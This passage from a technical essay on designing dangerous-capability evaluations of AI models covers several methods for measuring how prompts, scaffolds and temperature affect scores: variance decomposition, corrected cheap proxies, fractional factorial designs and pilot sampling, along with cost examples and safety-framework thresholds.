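Company safety frameworks are much less specific about what would count as enough. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria from established risk management. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it difficult to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. A commitment to "appropriate" elicitation would have the same weakness unless it stated which settings the evaluators would vary and how much they would spend. The scores reflect only written commitments, so a company may do more in practice.

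They also argue that thresholds should include a safety margin, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. A margin makes the result depend less on perfect elicitation. If the company in the example acted at 40 instead of 50, any configuration with the full scaffold would trigger a response, whichever prompt the evaluators chose.

### Settings nobody tried

A variance decomposition covers only the options that evaluators included. A setting that never changes contributes no variance, however much changing it would have moved the score. Suppose fine-tuning would add 15 points to all eight scores in the example. Evaluators who never tried it would get the same scores and variance shares as for a model that fine-tuning could not improve. But with fine-tuning, every configuration with the full scaffold would reach 50, including those with the terse prompt.

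Proxy runs cannot reveal the omission, because the correction compares the two evaluations only in configurations that the evaluators chose. More repeats would only narrow the confidence intervals around variance shares for the wrong set of configurations.

AISI's list of elicitation techniques does not include fine-tuning. That may be reasonable for a model that outsiders can reach only through a company's servers, if the company does not let them fine-tune it. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, so an evaluation that varies only prompts and scaffolds misses something attackers can do.

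The best score from any search is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. Starace notes that, for this reason, METR treats its published estimates of the length of tasks AI agents can complete as reasonable lower bounds. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others, so the bound may be looser for some models than others.

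## When the corrected-proxy design beats a plain grid of runs

For a small study, the obvious alternative to a corrected proxy is to run every configuration. Four prompts, four scaffolds and three temperatures make 48 configurations. Suppose each evaluation has 40 tasks at $3 each, for a total of $120. The $3 figure is illustrative, but it is close to the median of $3.26 that Ndzomga records for bug-fixing tasks. One pass over the grid costs $5,760, and five passes cost $28,800. Pick-freeze with 100 rows takes five evaluations per row, or 500 in total, and costs $60,000.

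The grid is also more precise. Pick-freeze draws configurations at random, so its estimates depend partly on which ones are drawn. That error is worth accepting when there are too many configurations to run, but 500 evaluations would be enough to run all 48 ten times. The grid's only error is run noise. If the noise and the total variance were the same as in the eight-score example, five passes would give an unimportant setting's total-effect index a standard error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 7 for pick-freeze, which would use about twice as many evaluations.

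The grid needs repeated runs of each configuration to measure run noise. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) tested every combination of two prompts, two reasoning modes and four temperatures on 39 mathematics problems, but collected only one response per problem in each configuration, so it did not measure this noise. Larger grids are feasible when runs are cheap. For example, *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) crosses six factors, giving 144 combinations.

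Adding a proxy to a full grid doesn't improve the estimate under the standard correction. If the expensive runs cover all 48 configurations equally, both proxy averages in the correction term are taken over those configurations and differ only by the proxy's own noise. The expensive scores still contain run noise, but a separate proxy run can't predict it.

A proxy that shares run noise with the full runs can still help. If the proxy is the first part of each full run, extra short runs help show whether the full runs had lucky starts. The gain is usually small. If the proxy costs a tenth as much as a full run and the correlation between the two sets of noise is 0.5, the best division of the budget lowers the variance by only 4%.

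A proxy is more useful when evaluators can't afford one full pass over all 48 configurations. At $10 per task, roughly what AISI pays for an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, a pass costs $19,200. With $8,000, evaluators could run 20 randomly chosen configurations in full and a cheap proxy on all 48. If the proxy and full scores had a correlation of 0.9, the proxy would remove 81% of the variance from choosing those 20, ignoring run noise.

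### Ten settings

Ten settings with three options each make 59,049 configurations, and one pass would cost $7.1 million. Pick-freeze with 100 rows takes 12 evaluations per row, or 1,200 in total, and costs $144,000. Random sampling now beats the full grid easily, and there is enough money at stake for a proxy to matter. By the gain formulas given earlier, these budgets would match the precision of the $144,000 study:

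| Proxy's cost | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $27,400 | $92,200 |
| 1% of an expensive run | $39,800 | $106,500 |
| 10% of an expensive run | $74,800 | $141,100 |

The top row shows the most that any proxy with that correlation could save. Real savings would be smaller, partly because each index has its own correlation. If the two scores correlate at 0.9, the correlation for a minor setting's main effect is only about 0.81, and the matching budget with a free proxy rises from $27,400 to $49,500.

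Run noise also limits how well a proxy can correlate with the expensive evaluation. With one attempt per task and the noise level from the earlier example, a proxy run separately can't have a correlation above 0.84. Reaching 0.9 would take a nearly perfect proxy and about two attempts per task, which would double the cost of every expensive evaluation.

The correction may also do little for small total effects. When Schäfer and colleagues corrected their one-dimensional blood-flow model with the zero-dimensional one, the errors in the total effects of wall thickness and stiffness stayed about the same. The correction did reduce the error for the vessel's radius, the most important input. A polynomial surrogate was 10 to 12 times faster than the corrected estimates in that comparison.

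### Fractional factorial designs

Evaluators can also run a planned fraction of the grid, chosen so that the effects they care about stay separate. In the eight-score example, they could run only the four configurations in which the temperature code equals the prompt code times the scaffold code:

| Prompt | Scaffold | Temperature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse (−1) | Plain (−1) | High (+1) | 33 |
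| Planning (+1) | Plain (−1) | Low (−1) | 27 |
| Terse (−1) | Full (+1) | Low (−1) | 41 |
| Planning (+1) | Full (+1) | High (+1) | 59 |

The four runs give the correct effects for the prompt and the scaffold, 3 and 10. Scores average 46 at the high temperature and 34 at the low one, so temperature appears to move the score by 6 points either side of the mean. Its true effect is 1 point, and the other 5 come from the interaction between prompt and scaffold. Temperature and this interaction always change together in these four runs, so no analysis can separate their effects. An analysis would attribute 25% of the variance to temperature, when its true share is 0.7%.

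Statisticians classify fractional designs by their resolution. In a resolution III design like this one, main effects can be mixed up with interactions between two settings. Resolution IV separates main effects from those interactions but can mix the interactions with one another. Resolution V separates all of these effects from one another, provided that interactions among three or more settings are negligible.

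Researchers have started to use these designs on AI agents. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of a coding agent with a resolution IV design, running eight of the 16 combinations. It then ran the combination that the main effects predicted would be best, because the first eight did not include it. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) plans a resolution V test of five extensions to an agent, using 16 of the 32 combinations. It assumes that interactions among three or more extensions are negligible, and justifies this partly by citing a study of configurable software in which interactions between pairs of features were the most common kind. If the assumption fails, the test could not distinguish an interaction among the permission gate, subagents and plan mode from one between the to-do list and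 the method for compressing the agent's history.

For ten settings with three options each, a resolution V design needs 243 configurations. One pass evaluates each option of each setting 81 times and costs $29,160, about the same as the best case for a free proxy with a correlation of 0.9. With the noise and variance of the running example, the main-effect index of an unimportant setting would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. In the two-option example, the standard error was about 10 points using pick-freeze with 100 rows and Owen's estimator, even without run noise.

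Much smaller designs can find the largest effects. Francom and Nachtsheim used a definitive screening design, which tests each input at three levels and needs only a few more than twice as many runs as inputs. With 25 runs of their material-strength model, they found that one of ten inputs explained 58% of the variation and three inputs and their interactions explained 95%. The results agreed with those of methods that need far more computation. At $120 per run, 25 runs of an AI evaluation would cost $3,000. However, their model had no run-to-run noise. With the noise of the running example, each estimated effect would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, small enough to detect the scaffold's 10-point effect but not temperature's 1-point effect. These designs suit numerical settings such as token limits, and evaluators can adapt them to settings with two named options, but they don't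 work for a choice among three named scaffolds.

Prompts can have too many components even for a standard fractional design. *TCARD* (2026) considers 15 optional instructions, such as giving the model a role or asking it to check its work. If each prompt includes exactly three, there are 455 possible prompts, and the paper's designs screen the instructions with 21 of them. An evaluator could use a screen like this to choose a few prompts for the main study.

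#### Analysing the runs with a mixed-effects model

Evaluators can use a fractional design to choose which configurations to run and a mixed-effects model to analyse the results. Results that go missing at random have little effect on the model's estimates. When Kishore deleted 3% of the simulated ratings at random, no variance component changed by more than 0.001. Missing results from crashed agent runs are a bigger problem because crashes are rarely random.

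The model cannot make up for data missing from the design, so with only the four runs above, it could not separate the effect of temperature from the interaction. Evaluators who only want to describe the options they listed should treat the settings as fixed effects and the tasks as random. This avoids the very wide intervals that come from treating a few options as a sample.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) takes this approach, with a separate random intercept for each test question, and adjusts its main tests for multiple comparisons. Ten settings have ten main effects and 45 pairwise interactions. Without an adjustment, about three of these 55 effects would look significant at the 5% level even if none were real.

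Evaluators could run 243 randomly chosen configurations instead of a planned fraction. A three-way interaction would then add a little noise to many estimates instead of being mistaken for one particular pairwise interaction. The estimates would be less precise, however, because the 201 coefficients for the mean, the main effects and the pairwise interactions would no longer be cleanly separated. The mixed model would have to pull weak estimates towards zero to keep them stable.

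The corrected-proxy design makes sense in fairly narrow circumstances, when the full grid is unaffordable, interactions among three or more settings may matter, and a very cheap proxy correlates at about 0.9 with the expensive evaluation. Pick-freeze includes interactions of every order in its total effects without modeling them. If pairwise interactions are enough, a planned fraction of the grid is usually the better choice.

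### Procedure for a corrected-proxy study

1. Define the settings, their options and the probability of each option. Group settings that cannot vary independently. If the full grid or a suitable fraction is affordable, stop here and run that.
2. Run a paired pilot. Draw pick-freeze rows at random and run both evaluations on every configuration in them, with the same model, access and safeguards. Repeat some runs to measure the noise.
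3. Estimate the correlation across settings, with an interval, for each index that matters. *High-dimensional and higher-order multifidelity Monte Carlo estimators* (2018) recommends correlating the quantities that each estimator averages, instead of reusing the plan that is best for the mean.
4. Divide the remaining budget between expensive and proxy runs, and set a minimum number of expensive rows. Schäfer and colleagues' smallest budget bought only three rows of three-dimensional simulations, and repeated estimates for one of the outputs had large outliers.
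5. Run both evaluations on the shared rows and the proxy alone on the additional rows. Choose the shared rows at random from the same distribution as the rest. Do not change the grader or the scaffold software partway through.
6. Calculate the corrected numerators and total variance, and subtract the expensive evaluation's run noise before dividing.
7. Bootstrap the results, meaning that the whole calculation is repeated on resampled data, perhaps 2,000 times. Resample entire pick-freeze rows, keeping each row's expensive and proxy scores together. Resample the tasks as well if the conclusion is meant to cover other tasks, using the same draw of tasks in every configuration. Each repetition should recalculate the noise and the weight.
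8. Report an interval for every index, along with the options, their probabilities, the correlation and the estimate from the expensive runs alone.

When evaluators bootstrap results from a grid or a planned fraction, they should keep every configuration and resample only tasks and attempts. The configurations in these designs are not a random sample, and resampling them would destroy the balance of the design.

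*Active Pilot Sampling for Multi-fidelity Estimation in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) also requires weights that are independent of the final runs, which a separate pilot provides. But with ten settings, ten pilot rows take 120 expensive evaluations and cost $14,400, more than half of the $27,400 in the best case above. The split-half method described earlier avoids most of this waste.

Published savings often leave out the compute used for the pilot. According to *Automated Model Tuning for Multifidelity Uncertainty Propagation in Trajectory Simulation* (2025), most of the literature counts it separately from the budget. *Optimally balancing exploration and exploitation to automate multi-fidelity statistical estimation* (2025) likewise says that existing methods ignore it when dividing the budget. Schäfer and colleagues' main pilot used 150 three-dimensional simulations, while their final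 estimates used between 15 and 45.

### How a small pilot can mislead

Suppose evaluators run both evaluations in ten random configurations and find a correlation of 0.6. The usual 95% interval comes from Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation *r* from *n* pairs into a quantity with a nearly normal distribution:

$$z = \frac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{interval for } z:\; z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

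Here *z* is 0.693 and its interval runs from −0.048 to 1.434. Converting back gives a correlation between −0.05 and 0.89, so the proxy could be anywhere from useless to excellent.

If the proxy costs 1% as much as an expensive run and the evaluators plan for a correlation of 0.6, they expect 26% less variance in the mean than from spending everything on expensive runs. The result depends on the true correlation:

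| True correlation | Variance compared with expensive runs alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41% higher |
| 0.3 | 7.5% higher |
| 0.6 | 26% lower |
| 0.9 | 60% lower |

Even in the last case they lose something, because planning for 0.9 would have lowered the variance by 72%.

A larger pilot helps only if the estimate is well away from the break-even correlation. For a proxy at 1% of the cost, break-even is about 0.20, and 19 pairs with a correlation of 0.6 would put the whole interval above that. For a proxy at 10% of the cost, break-even is about 0.57, and the same estimate would need about 2,600 pairs. If the estimated correlation is 0.9, ten pairs are enough in both cases, because the interval runs from 0.62 to 0.98, above both break-even values.

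Engineers have the same problem. In *Sample correlation adjustments for robust Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo under limited pilot sampling*, Stanley, Coons and colleagues (2026) note that pilots often have only 5 to 20 pairs. They found that errors in the estimated correlation did far more damage than errors in the standard deviations. In simulations of a sounding rocket's flight, using the cheap model with only five pilot pairs did not, on average, improve estimates of the rocket's final speed.

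Adjusting the estimated correlation to guard against the worst plausible case restored an improvement there and raised the average variance reduction over 16 outputs by 8.6%. In the two-model test, the adjustment was better at every true correlation with up to 15 pairs. But it assumes the true correlation is positive, which evaluators can't take for granted because a prompt can raise quiz scores and lower agentic ones.

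Combining several proxies makes a small pilot riskier, because there are more correlations to get wrong. Stanley and colleagues found that, with fewer than ten pairs, flexible methods for combining models did worse than a simple one. The flexible methods could also predict a variance ten times smaller than the true one. An evaluator who reported that predicted variance would be much too confident, so the intervals should come from resampling the final data.

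In *Bayesian Covariance Uncertainty for Adaptive Pilot-Sampling Termination in Multi-fidelity Uncertainty Quantification*, Coons, Jivani and Huan (2025) show how to decide when the pilot is large enough. They start with a range of plausible correlations and narrow it as pairs arrive. The pilot ends when the expected benefit of a better plan no longer justifies the compute needed for more pairs. For an AI evaluation, results from an older model could supply the starting range, but that range would be misleading if the new model responded differently to the settings.

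### When to drop the proxy

Evaluators should drop a proxy if the whole interval for its correlation lies below break-even. If the interval includes break-even and a few more pairs would settle the question, they can buy those pairs. If a few more pairs wouldn't settle it, spending the money on expensive runs is safer. In the ten-pair example, the proxy could increase variance by 41%, which is larger than the 26% reduction the evaluators expected.

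A proxy that lacks one of the settings may still be worth keeping for the others, but not if the missing setting accounts for most of the variance.

Evaluators can detect floor effects by comparing the proxy's variance across configurations with its run noise. At a success rate of 2% on 40 equally difficult tasks, the noise variance is 4.9 squared percentage points. If the variance of the pilot's proxy scores across configurations is about the same, the scores show no detectable effect of the settings. If the evaluators then switch to easier tasks or a higher token limit, they need to run a new pilot for the changed proxy.

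A correction term as large as the estimate itself is also a warning. If the expensive runs give the scaffold a main-effect variance of 30 and the correction adds another 30, half of the answer comes from the proxy and its estimated weight. Evaluators can check whether such a correction is plausible. For a mean, its typical size is

$$\alpha\,\sigma_g\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{m}}$$

The correction in the earlier four-run example was 4.8 points. This is unremarkable, because the typical size of a correction with four expensive runs is 3.6 points, given a weight of 0.80, a proxy standard deviation of 9 and many proxy runs. With 20 expensive runs, the typical size would be 1.6 points, and a correction of 4.8 would suggest that the paired proxy runs differed from the others in some way, such as a changed grader. If the correction is large but plausible, there are too few expensive runs, and the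 evaluators should run more or report only the results of the expensive runs.

Evaluators should write these rules down before the main runs. If they decide whether to keep the proxy after seeing how it changes the shares, they can pick the answer they prefer, and the bootstrap interval won't account for that choice.
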